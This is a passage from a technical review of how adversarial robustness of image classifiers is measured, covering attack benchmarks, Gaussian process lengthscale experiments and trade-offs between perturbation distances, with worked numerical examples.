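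*Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) still describes exact verification as generally requiring too much computation to be practical. Incomplete verifiers need less computation because they solve a simplified problem. They can prove a lower bound on the minimum distance, but this bound can be far too low because they may fail to prove that a robust input is robust.

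Rounding causes problems even for exact methods, because the closest adversarial example lies on the decision boundary, where a tiny numerical error can change the label. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one verifier's proof of robustness and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require the altered input to stay within the exact limits.

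### Comparing attacks with the best known result

On larger networks, evaluators have to compare attacks with one another. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to do this under equal conditions. It allows each attack 2,000 queries per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps, since network evaluations and gradient computations both count as queries. When an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns correct predictions and zero gradients so the attack makes no further progress. It also saves the smallest successful perturbation it finds, whatever the attack's own code returns.

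For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. It doubles or halves ε until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, then narrows the range by binary search. The search divides the 2,000 queries among ten runs of the attack.

The smallest distance that any attack finds for an image becomes the reference for that image. These reference distances produce a robustness curve at least as low as any single attack's. The optimality score compares the areas under the curves:

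score = (A × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A × ε₀ − area under the reference curve)

A is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. Both areas are measured over budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples below ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly. Attack P finds distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and attack Q finds 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The smaller distances for each image are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so ε₀ is 0.5.

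| Budget | Robust accuracy, P | Robust accuracy, Q | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 to just under 0.2 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.2 to just under 0.3 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 to just under 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 to just under 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Area up to 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

P scores (0.5 − 0.325) / (0.5 − 0.30) = 87.5%, and Q scores 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%. P's distance of 0.6 for the last image does not lower its score, because the calculation ends at 0.5. P would have had the same score if it had failed on that image.

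One very robust image can also reduce the effect of the gaps on all the others. If both attacks find a distance of 5 for a fifth image, ε₀ rises to 5 and both scores become 98.9%, although the distances for the first four images have not changed. Cinà and colleagues intended the penalty to be smaller on robust networks, but as a result two networks can have equal scores but different errors in distance.

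### Leaders and faults

The benchmark covered 102 implementations of 20 attacks in more than 800 configurations, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. An attack's overall score for a dataset is its average score across that dataset's networks. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| Distance | Implementations | First | Second | One-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 6 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | Not tested |
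| L2 | 42 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | 37.9% |
| L-infinity | 33 | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | 62.9% |

The same attacks ranked first on ImageNet. Under L-infinity, the best attacks on both datasets were fixed-budget attacks with a search over ε. On CIFAR-10, even the basic iterative method scored 94.6%, ahead of every minimum-norm attack. The Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack scored about 62%, no better than the fast gradient sign method. The query limit probably explains part of this low score, since Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to run for many thousands of steps.

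Differences between implementations could matter more than differences between attacks. APGD's score under L1 fell from 90.9% to 26%, as mentioned earlier, because one library used five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets. With a higher query limit, the two versions might have been closer. The original code was not always the best. On ImageNet, the original APGD, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L-infinity, while another library's version, which used a loss based on ratios of logit differences, scored 95.9% and 97%. Some implementations also crashed, including a version of DeepFool that failed when a label equalled the number of classes.

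In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues use these results to argue that many robustness claims are unreliable because the tests are inconsistent. Researchers choose different networks and measures, library developers rewrite attacks without checking them against the originals, and some attacks get far more computation than others. Cinà and colleagues add that the problem also matters for regulation, since the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust.

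### How good is the reference?

A score of 98% means an attack came close to the best result in the benchmark, which may be far from the true minimum. The L0 reference is the least reliable, because it comes from only six implementations and most of the best results come from σ-zero. The six implementations did not include Sparse-AutoAttack, which did better than σ-zero in the pixel-count comparison described earlier.

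Different attacks can also miss the same adversarial example. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. They kept 206 of these hidden examples. PGD missed all of them, even with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps per run, and so did AutoAttack. An evaluator relying on those attacks would report 100% robust accuracy on these inputs, when the true figure is 0%. The misclassified regions were tiny. On one network with an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 from the hidden example.

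These networks were artificial, with two classes and no more than 75 features, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks contain such regions. Two verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, also wrongly certified some inputs with hidden adversarial examples as robust, because a library they shared mishandled one type of layer. The library's developers have since corrected the error.

### When unequal gaps reverse a ranking

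An attack that overestimated every distance by 10% on every classifier would still rank the classifiers correctly by median distance. It could rank them wrongly at a fixed budget if their robustness curves cross, because it would in effect be testing a smaller budget. The greater danger is an attack that works well on one classifier and badly on another. The table gives L2 optimality scores for four attacks on the five CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench.

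| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Gradient-masking defence | Adversarial training with data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 96.6% |
| APGD | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.8% | 58.3% | 77.0% | 67.3% | 94.4% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 95.6% |

FAB was close to the reference on most of the networks but did very badly on the gradient-masking defence. Although it fooled that network on 98.2% of images, nearly all of its perturbations were larger than ε₀. An evaluator who used only FAB would greatly overestimate this network's robustness but measure the undefended network's fairly accurately. FAB had done much better than PGD on the network with very large logits, so an attack that works against one kind of gradient masking can fail against another.

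Suppose classifier A has a true median distance of 0.30 and classifier B has one of 0.24. If an attack overestimates A's distance by 10% and B's by 50%, it reports 0.33 for A and 0.36 for B, and the less robust classifier comes first. In general, if A is truly more robust and the attack multiplies the two distances by a and b, the ranking is wrong when

b / a > (true distance for A) / (true distance for B)

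In Carlini and colleagues' L-infinity comparison, the true minimum distances differed by a factor of 4.2, and the average gaps between the distances the attack found and the true minimums were almost equal, so the gaps did not change the ranking. When two defences differ by only a few per cent, a small difference in the gaps can reverse their ranking.

Evaluators can make such errors less likely by running several attacks on every classifier and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each input. Scionis and colleagues build their evaluations on ensembles of this kind. The ranking of two classifiers on a particular input is certain only when a verifier's lower bound on the minimum perturbation for one exceeds an attack's upper bound for the other.

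## One Gaussian process classifier at two curvatures

When the ranking of two networks depends on the attack, the networks usually differ in design, training method or both, so the cause is hard to isolate. Grosse and colleagues compared pairs of Gaussian process classifiers that differed only in lengthscale. The short-lengthscale classifiers did better against large one-step perturbations, and the long-lengthscale classifiers did better against optimised attacks. But every attack was generated using another model, which weakens the result, especially for optimised attacks.

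### How the lengthscale works

A Gaussian process classifier labels an input by its similarity to the training examples. The usual measure of similarity is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, write as

k(x, x′) = v × exp(−‖x − x′‖₂² / (2l²))

where v sets the overall scale and l is the lengthscale. Two identical inputs have the maximum similarity. It falls to 61% of the maximum when they are one lengthscale apart, and to 1% at three lengthscales. The classifier's average score for a new input is a weighted sum over the N training examples:

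f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + α_N k(x, x_N)

Training sets the weights so that the score tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability. The exact calculation has no closed-form solution, so Grosse and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution of the scores with a Gaussian centred on its peak.

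With a short lengthscale, each training example affects only its immediate surroundings, so the score can change steeply over a small distance. With a long lengthscale, each example affects a wide area and the score changes gradually. Grosse and colleagues call these steep and flat curvature. They chose a Gaussian process classifier because they could set the curvature before training and keep it fixed, whereas in a neural network training determines it.

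### Why a steep function need not be easier to fool

Grosse and colleagues expected the long lengthscale to resist more attacks, because a larger perturbation is needed to change a flat function's output by a given amount. But a flat function may also have a smaller margin to lose. Suppose there is one feature and one training example of each class, at 0 and at 1, with weights of 1 and −1 and v = 1. The scores are as follows:

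| Position | Score, l = 0.25 | Score, l = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (example of the first class) | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (example of the second class) | −1.00 | −0.12 |
| 2 (no training data nearby) | −0.0003 | −0.28 |

The short-lengthscale function is about nine times as steep at the boundary as the long-lengthscale one. But both boundaries lie at 0.5, so an attacker starting from 0 must move the same distance in both cases. As with linear classifiers, the distance depends on the margin as well as the slope.

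A related problem in measuring robustness is that strong regularisation shrinks all of a classifier's scores, so a fixed threshold for a "confident" mistake can become impossible to reach. Smith and colleagues therefore set the thresholds at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training examples' scores and count how many features an attacker must change to get from one to the other.

The last row shows a more important difference between the lengthscales. At position 2, the short-lengthscale classifier barely favours either class, while the long-lengthscale classifier favours the second class more strongly than it does at that class's own training example.

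### The experiment

Grosse and colleagues built eight two-class tasks from six datasets. Hidost contains benign and malicious files, Drebin Android apps, and SVHN photographs of house numbers. The other three were a spam dataset, a forged-banknote dataset and MNIST. For each task, they trained classifiers at many lengthscales and picked two with similar accuracy on clean data.

| Task | Training examples | Short l | Accuracy | Long l | Accuracy |
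|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost | 500 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 1.9 | 99.6% |
| Drebin | 750 | 0.5 | 94.0% | 1.9 | 94.8% |
| Spam | 500 | 0.3 | 91.7% | 5 | 90.2% |
| Banknotes | 500 | 0.3 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| MNIST, 9 or 1 | 500 | 1 | 98.3% | 8 | 99.5% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 500 | 1 | 93.4% | 8 | 97.1% |
| SVHN, 9 or 1 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.5% | 16 | 87.6% |
| SVHN, 1 or 0 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.7% | 16 | 88.7% |

The two settings differ by a factor that ranges from 2 on SVHN to about 17 on spam. Their accuracies also match less closely on some tasks than on others, with a gap of 3.7 percentage points for 3s and 8s.

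To keep the attacks independent of either lengthscale, Grosse and colleagues computed them on neural networks, linear support vector machines and a substitute Gaussian process classifier. They then counted how many adversarial examples each of the two target classifiers still labelled correctly. The attacks fell into three groups:

- Jacobian-based attacks, including the saliency map attack, which they pooled into one category.
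- The fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.
- The Carlini-Wagner attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity.

The short lengthscale was better overall, particularly against the fast gradient sign method with ε above 0.01. The long lengthscale was better against optimised attacks such as Carlini-Wagner L2. According to an earlier version of the paper, the long lengthscale also did better against some of the Jacobian-based attacks.

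The paper plots these results as differences in accuracy, but values above zero favour the short lengthscale according to the text and the long one according to the caption. Grosse and colleagues' conference slides don't resolve this, because the closing slide reverses an earlier slide's finding for optimised attacks. The paper's written conclusions are a better guide than the plot, since the direction is the same in the introduction, the discussion of results and the final section, but they don't include the size of the difference for each attack.

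### Empty regions and unsteady boundaries

Grosse and colleagues explain the result with a two-feature dataset in which the classes form interlocking half-moons. A large one-step attack can carry an input past the other class's data into a region with no training examples. A long-lengthscale classifier extends the other class's label into this region, so the attack succeeds even though it has moved the input much too far. In the one-feature example, this corresponds to a move from 0 to 2. A short-lengthscale classifier has a different weakness: its boundary is irregular, so an attack can cross it with small, well-chosen moves.

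The kernel formula shows how differently the two MNIST classifiers treat these perturbations. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a sign step of 0.3 can have an L2 length of up to 8.4. At that length, the altered image has 58% of the maximum similarity to the original when l = 8, but only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of it when l = 1. A perturbation of length 1.76, the Carlini-Wagner average on MNIST for random targets, leaves a similarity of 98% at l = 8 and 21% at l = 1.

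This account makes the short-lengthscale classifier's success less impressive. Its score is close to zero far from the training data, but it must still pick one of two labels if it cannot abstain. If it gives every such image the same label, it will be right about half the time on balanced classes. A long-lengthscale classifier that confidently gives the label the attack aims for could be wrong every time. The short-lengthscale classifier could therefore lead by up to 50 percentage points without recognising any of the altered images.

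### Letting the classifier reject inputs

A classifier can avoid such guesses by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Grosse and colleagues let their classifier reject any input with a score of zero and counted a rejected adversarial example as a success for the defender. Rejection made no difference with a long lengthscale. With a short one, it hurt in two cases, both on Hidost, and otherwise helped or had no effect. Most Hidost files belong to one class, and when the classifier had to label zero-score inputs, its labels happened to favour that class.

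In the earlier version of the paper, the long lengthscale lost its advantage in many cases once both classifiers could reject inputs. Grosse and colleagues attribute the advantage in those cases to a default label that was correct by chance. Some of the apparent trade-off between the lengthscales therefore came from requiring the classifiers to label every input.

Rejection can also make a classifier less useful. On Drebin, the short-lengthscale classifier's clean accuracy fell from 94% to 54.4% when it could reject inputs. Grosse and colleagues' formal analysis describes the extreme case, a classifier that accepts only inputs within a fixed distance of a training example. An attacker can't fool it if every point within that distance truly belongs to the example's class. But the equivalent Gaussian process treats all its training examples as unrelated, so it learns nothing beyond them.

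### What transferred attacks measure

An attack computed on one model tests another only to the extent that their gradients agree. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives this for a small L2 step of length ε:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖₂ × cos θ

Here g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between g and the gradient of the source model, which the attacker used to compute the attack. Suppose a long-lengthscale classifier has a gradient of length 2 and cos θ = 0.8, while a short-lengthscale classifier has a gradient of length 4 and cos θ = 0.3. A transferred step of length 0.1 raises their losses by 0.16 and 0.12 respectively, so the long-lengthscale classifier looks more vulnerable. A direct step of the same length raises them by 0.2 and 0.4, which reverses the ranking. A linear support vector machine has the same gradient everywhere, so attacks computed on it probably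 align better with the gradient of a smooth classifier than with that of an irregular one.

A further problem with optimised attacks is that a minimal perturbation stops just across the source model's boundary and may not cross the target's. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) measured this effect in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness in Gaussian Process Hybrid Deep Networks*. Their hybrid networks replace the last layer of a convolutional network with a Gaussian process. The table gives the error rates of three MNIST models on Carlini-Wagner L2 examples, excluding failed attacks. The first row covers the whole clean test set, and the others cover up to 1,000 images each.

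| Model attacked | Standard network | Hybrid | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Standard network | 100% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Hybrid | 3.1% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Deeper network | 1.4% | 1.3% | 100% |

Examples that always fooled the model they targeted barely raised the other models' error rates, which were 1.2% and 1.6% on CIFAR-10 after transfer. If Grosse and colleagues' optimised examples transferred as poorly, they would be a weak test of both lengthscales. The comparison would mostly reflect accuracy on nearly clean images, which is 3.7 points higher with the long lengthscale for 3s and 8s. This problem is less likely to affect their result for large one-step attacks, because those perturbations are big enough to move an image well past a decision boundary.

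### Distance, steps and size changed together

Even with perfect transfer, the experiment could not show which property of an attack favours which lengthscale. The fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack differ in distance, number of steps and optimisation. The Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack uses the same distance as the fast gradient sign method, but still differs from it in the other two.

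The six values of ε are more informative because only the size of the perturbation changes between them. Every attack in the series took a single step, but the short lengthscale's advantage was clearest when ε was above 0.01. This suggests that the advantage comes from large perturbations rather than from one-step attacks in general, which fits the explanation based on empty regions.

Direct tests could separate the other properties. Comparing one-step and iterative attacks at the same L-infinity budget would show the effect of extra steps, and comparing iterative attacks with matched settings in L2 and L-infinity would show the effect of the distance measure. Comparing a minimum-norm attack with a fixed-budget attack under the same distance measure would show whether optimisation matters once both have searched thoroughly.

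### Direct attacks on similar classifiers

Support vector machines with an RBF kernel also score an input by a weighted sum of similarities, so direct attacks on them provide some evidence. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* compares pairs of classifiers with similar accuracy at telling 8s from 9s. Its two RBF classifiers have the same kernel width, equivalent to a lengthscale of about 7.1, but different regularisation strengths. The more regularised and therefore smoother classifier was more robust to a direct iterative L2 attack. The smoother classifier in every other pair was also more robust.

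Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, varied the lengthscale itself and found the reverse, with shorter lengthscales generally improving robustness to direct iterative attacks. The pattern was less regular for the RBF kernel than for a related kernel with a sharper peak. These results don't necessarily conflict, because regularisation changes the weights while the lengthscale changes the similarities they multiply. But they count against a simple rule that short lengthscales resist one-step attacks and long ones resist iterative attacks.

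Tiny gradients could also make a short lengthscale look robust under direct attack. In the one-feature example, the slope at the first training point is about 0.005 for l = 0.25 and 0.22 for l = 2, even though the boundary is equally close. Yadav and colleagues checked their standard kernel classifiers for gradient masking with an attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs, and found no sign of it. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because this attack also gets little information from outputs that barely change.

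The lengthscale's effect can also be irregular under L0. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification (2019)*, an earlier version of Smith and colleagues' paper, computes guaranteed lower bounds on the number of features an attacker must change to turn one confident label into the other. More regularisation usually raised the bound, but on the banknote data very short lengthscales also gave robust classifiers. This is stronger evidence that neither short nor long lengthscales are always safer than Grosse and colleagues' results provide, because the bounds don't depend on an attack transferring.

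### Direct attacks on hybrid networks

Bradshaw and colleagues also attacked their hybrid networks directly. On MNIST, the hybrid's error rate under the fast gradient sign method rose much more slowly than the standard network's. However, examples computed on the standard network fooled the hybrid more often than examples computed on the hybrid itself, so the direct attack had missed some adversarial examples.

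Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that, on a strongly curved classifier, moving an input away from its current class may not move it towards another, so the classifier becomes less certain without changing the label. The attack was more effective against the CIFAR-10 hybrid. Very small perturbations fooled both types of network on CIFAR-10, though the hybrid still had the lower error rate.

The hybrid also seemed more robust to the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. On MNIST, the attack failed on 381 of 1,000 images for the hybrid and on none for the standard network. Where it succeeded on both networks, the perturbations for the hybrid were on average 0.529 longer with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, or about 0.26 longer on the usual scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, 207 of 1,000 attacks on the hybrid failed.

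Those failures can't show that no adversarial example exists. The attack has no fixed L2 budget, so it could in principle turn a digit into any other digit that the hybrid classifies correctly. It more likely failed because it was poorly matched to the model. The hybrid has no logits, so Bradshaw and colleagues reconstructed logit differences from its probabilities. Those probabilities level off at 99.9% when the model clearly favours one class, which probably left the attack with very small gradients. Bradshaw and colleagues used the default settings and note that tuning might make the attack stronger.

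The hybrid did become appropriately uncertain, with its predictions moving towards equal probabilities for all classes as one-step perturbations computed on the standard network grew. This is useful if a system can refer uncertain cases to a person, but it doesn't mean the hybrid labels the altered images correctly. The study also doesn't test Grosse and colleagues' claim about curvature, because it compares hybrids with ordinary networks rather than one lengthscale with another.

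### Guaranteed bounds against a one-step attack

Blaas, Patane and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, avoided the uncertainty about weak attacks by calculating how far a class probability can move within an L-infinity budget. Their method finds the highest and lowest probability over the whole set of allowed inputs. To find the lowest, it works as follows:

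1. Bound the mean and variance of the classifier's score over the set.
2. Convert these into a value that the probability cannot fall below.
3. Evaluate the classifier at a few points in the set. The lowest probability found there is an upper limit on the true minimum.
4. If the two limits are too far apart, split the set and repeat the calculation on the parts, starting with the one that has the lowest bound.

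The method always reaches the chosen precision after a finite number of splits. Blaas and colleagues compared it with a version of the fast gradient sign method for Gaussian processes on four test inputs. One came from an artificial two-feature dataset, one from spam data and two from MNIST images of 3s and 8s. The bounds showed that adversarial examples existed for all four, but the one-step attack succeeded only on the spam input, where the classifier was close to linear. On the two-feature input, the gradient pointed away from the boundary, so no step length would have worked. On the MNIST images, the attack failed even with a budget of 1, which allows a pixel to take any value.

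Four inputs are too few to show how often one-step attacks fail, but they show that a high score against a one-step attack isn't reliable evidence of robustness for this type of model. Grosse and colleagues' transferred attacks could avoid a misleading gradient in the target, but only if the source model gave a better direction.

The bounds would be ideal for comparing two lengthscales, but they are impractical for whole images because, in the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of features that can change. Blaas and colleagues therefore let only ten pixels change in one MNIST image and three in the other. In a separate timing test with a budget of 0.25, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds as the number of pixels grew to ten.

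In other experiments, they found that robustness also depends on the approximation used to train the classifier. They compared the Laplace approximation with expectation propagation, which usually estimates the distribution of scores more accurately. For each dataset, they measured how widely the class probability could vary around 50 test inputs. On the two-feature and MNIST data, classifiers trained with expectation propagation were about five times as robust by this measure. Grosse and colleagues used the Laplace approximation throughout, so their results may not hold for Gaussian process classifiers trained in other ways, even at the same lengthscales.

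## How rankings of adversarially trained networks change with distance and budget

Adversarial training makes a network resist the kinds of perturbations its training attack produces, which depend on the distance used. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3 never turns a black pixel white, so the network isn't trained against an L0 attack that does this to four pixels. A network can therefore be the most robust of a group under the distance used in its training and one of the least robust under another. Rankings can also change with the budget under a single distance, because a network trained at one budget may fail at a slightly larger one.

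### Data on which no classifier resists both attacks

Training on more kinds of attack doesn't always solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for the artificial data mentioned earlier. In that data, one strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1. The many weak features are mostly noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero.

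Suppose each input has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features with means of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. The sum of the weak features averages 300 or −300, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the means of all the weak features but can barely move the strong one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1 but can change the sum of the weak ones by at most 2.

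An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features lean towards −1 could be a +1 example altered by the L-infinity attacker or a −1 example altered by the L1 attacker. The two attacks produce identical distributions of inputs, so no classifier can tell these cases apart. Any classifier's error rates under the two attacks must therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than giving every input the same label. The L1 attacker changes only one feature, so the same conflict arises with an L0 budget of one.

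Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data is more complicated, and the proof doesn't show that every image classifier faces such a severe conflict. The argument also doesn't extend to L2, which is its own dual.

### An L-infinity defence under L2 and L0 attack

The best-known early example of this problem is an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained with L-infinity PGD at a budget of 0.3. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested this network under the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances, along with their own model, analysis by synthesis (ABS). ABS learns to generate images of each digit and picks the digit that best explains the input. For every model and image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any of their attacks found. The table gives median distances, with accuracy at a fixed budget in brackets.

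| Model | L2 (budget 1.5) | L-infinity (budget 0.3) | L0 (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 (8%) | 0.08 (0%) | 9 (19%) |
| Network with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.9 (3%) | 0.34 (64%) | 11 (38%) |
| Madry and colleagues' network | 1.4 (35%) | 0.34 (88%) | 4 (0%) |
| ABS | 2.3 (80%) | 0.23 (8%) | 22 (78%) |
| ABS with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 1.3 (39%) | 0.44 (77%) | 36 (82%) |

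Madry and colleagues' network had the highest accuracy under L-infinity but was the weakest under L0, where it did worse than the ordinary network. Under L2, it was only slightly better than the ordinary network. Rounding the pixels gave the same median L-infinity distance as Madry and colleagues' network, because a black pixel raised by 0.3 rounds back to 0.

The ranking also depended on the budget. At 0.3, Madry and colleagues' network was 11 points ahead of the rounded version of ABS, but the Madry network's accuracy fell from 88% to 50% by about 0.34. Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured the rounded ABS. Risse and colleagues saw a related pattern in networks trained with margin regularisation on MNIST and a dataset of clothing images. The slope of the networks' robustness curves changed near the training budget of 0.1, which could mean that training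 had pushed the decision boundaries just past that distance.

The L0 comparison used only two attacks, neither of which follows gradients. Even so, stronger attacks could only lower the measured robustness of Madry and colleagues' network. The advantage of ABS is less certain because its structure prevents attackers from computing ordinary gradients, which Schott and colleagues concede may have helped it.

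The L2 result depended heavily on the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted labels. Madry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5, but this attack reduced it to 1.4. Tramèr and Boneh found the reason in the first layer of a similar network, whose units output zero until a pixel rose past a threshold near the training budget. An L2 attacker can push a few black pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero and so doesn't show that this would work. An L-infinity attacker can't push a black pixel that far, so the zero gradient barely affects L-infinity attacks.

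### Training on several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh then trained MNIST networks on one or several kinds of attack. "Worst-case" training uses the most damaging of the L1, L2 and L-infinity examples for each image, and "average" training uses all three. The last column of the table gives union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under every attack in every distance tested, so it can't exceed the network's lowest accuracy for a single distance.

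| Training | L-infinity, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Average | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Worst-case | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

A network that matched each specialist on that specialist's distance could have reached a union accuracy of 71.8%, but the best network reached 52.4%. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of the gap to the same thresholds. The network learned these thresholds to resist the L-infinity examples, but they hid the gradients that the L1 and L2 training attacks needed. Some of the loss on MNIST may therefore come from weak training attacks rather than an unavoidable conflict.

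The CIFAR-10 results were less extreme and asymmetrical. Training on L-infinity perturbations of 4/255 gave 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks but only 16.4% against L1 perturbations of about 7.8. Training on those L1 perturbations gave 66.2% accuracy against L1 attacks and 53.4% against L-infinity attacks. Worst-case training reached a union accuracy of 61.1%, five points below the 66.2% that would have been possible without a trade-off.

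These comparisons use one budget per distance, so a badly matched pair of budgets could exaggerate the difference between distances. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* by running 32 attacks of five types, over ranges of budgets, on networks that classify images into 100 ImageNet classes. Each range ran from perturbations small enough to train on with little loss of accuracy to ones that seriously damaged accuracy or confused people. When they deliberately used unequal ranges, L1 attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. Across the full ranges, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks, but higher accuracy against all the other types.

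### Thirty defences and four distances

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a much broader comparison of 20 CIFAR-10 networks (C1 to C20) and ten ImageNet networks (I1 to I10). They tested the networks under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, using 1,000 images for each test. Twelve of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained against L-infinity attacks, four against L2, two against L0, one against L1, and one against L1, L2 and L-infinity together. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against L-infinity attacks.

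Scionis and colleagues used a different ensemble of minimum-norm attacks for each distance. They built each ensemble by starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack most improved the optimality score per extra query. σ-zero received most of the L0 queries. A new minimum-norm version of APGD, which adjusts its budget much as FMN does, received most of the L1 and L-infinity queries. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the networks and checked them on the other 13. The largest ensembles, which used 12,000 queries per image, had almost the same optimality scores on both groups.

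To compare defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues defined the Defense Optimality Index:

index = area under the defence's robustness curve / area under the best-in-pool curve

The best-in-pool curve belongs to an imaginary defence. For each image, this defence has the largest minimum distance that any real defence achieved. Each image adds a strip to the area under a robustness curve, with a height of 1/N and a length equal to the image's distance dᵢ. The area is therefore the mean distance. If dᵢ* is the largest distance for image i in the pool, then

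index = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / (d₁* + d₂* + … + d_N*)

Suppose the ensemble finds these L-infinity distances for two defences and three images:

| Image | Defence P | Defence Q | Larger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

P scores 0.12 / 0.13 = 92% and Q scores 0.09 / 0.13 = 69%. At a budget of 0.025, though, Q labels all three images correctly and P labels only two. P scores higher on the index because its third image withstands a large perturbation. The index removes the need to choose one budget by weighting all budgets equally, including those that may be too small or too large to matter in practice. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

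Adding a very robust defence to the pool would increase the denominator and lower the other defences' scores, but it wouldn't change their order, since every defence's total has the same divisor. In each distance, the defences are ranked by their mean distances.

### Reversals on CIFAR-10

The table gives the ranks of seven CIFAR-10 networks out of 20, with the index as a percentage in brackets.

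| Network | Trained for | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L-infinity | 13 (36.0) | 14 (25.5) | 16 (54.2) | 1 (87.7) |
| C10 | L-infinity | 19 (23.5) | 16 (24.2) | 13 (56.4) | 9 (70.7) |
| C12 | L-infinity | 8 (41.2) | 7 (31.6) | 6 (60.5) | 6 (78.0) |
| C11 | L2 | 5 (50.1) | 2 (64.1) | 1 (82.0) | 12 (54.5) |
| C8 | L1 | 3 (63.4) | 1 (81.9) | 3 (73.9) | 16 (43.3) |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 2 (64.6) | 3 (60.0) | 7 (60.4) | 15 (45.6) |
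| C16 | L0 | 1 (72.2) | 18 (17.3) | 18 (19.9) | 18 (13.5) |

C6 leads under L-infinity but is in the bottom half under every other distance. C16 leads under L0 and is third from last in the rest. Accuracy at the standard budgets shows how much these differences can matter:

| Network | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| C11 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
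| C8 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| C9 | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| C16 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

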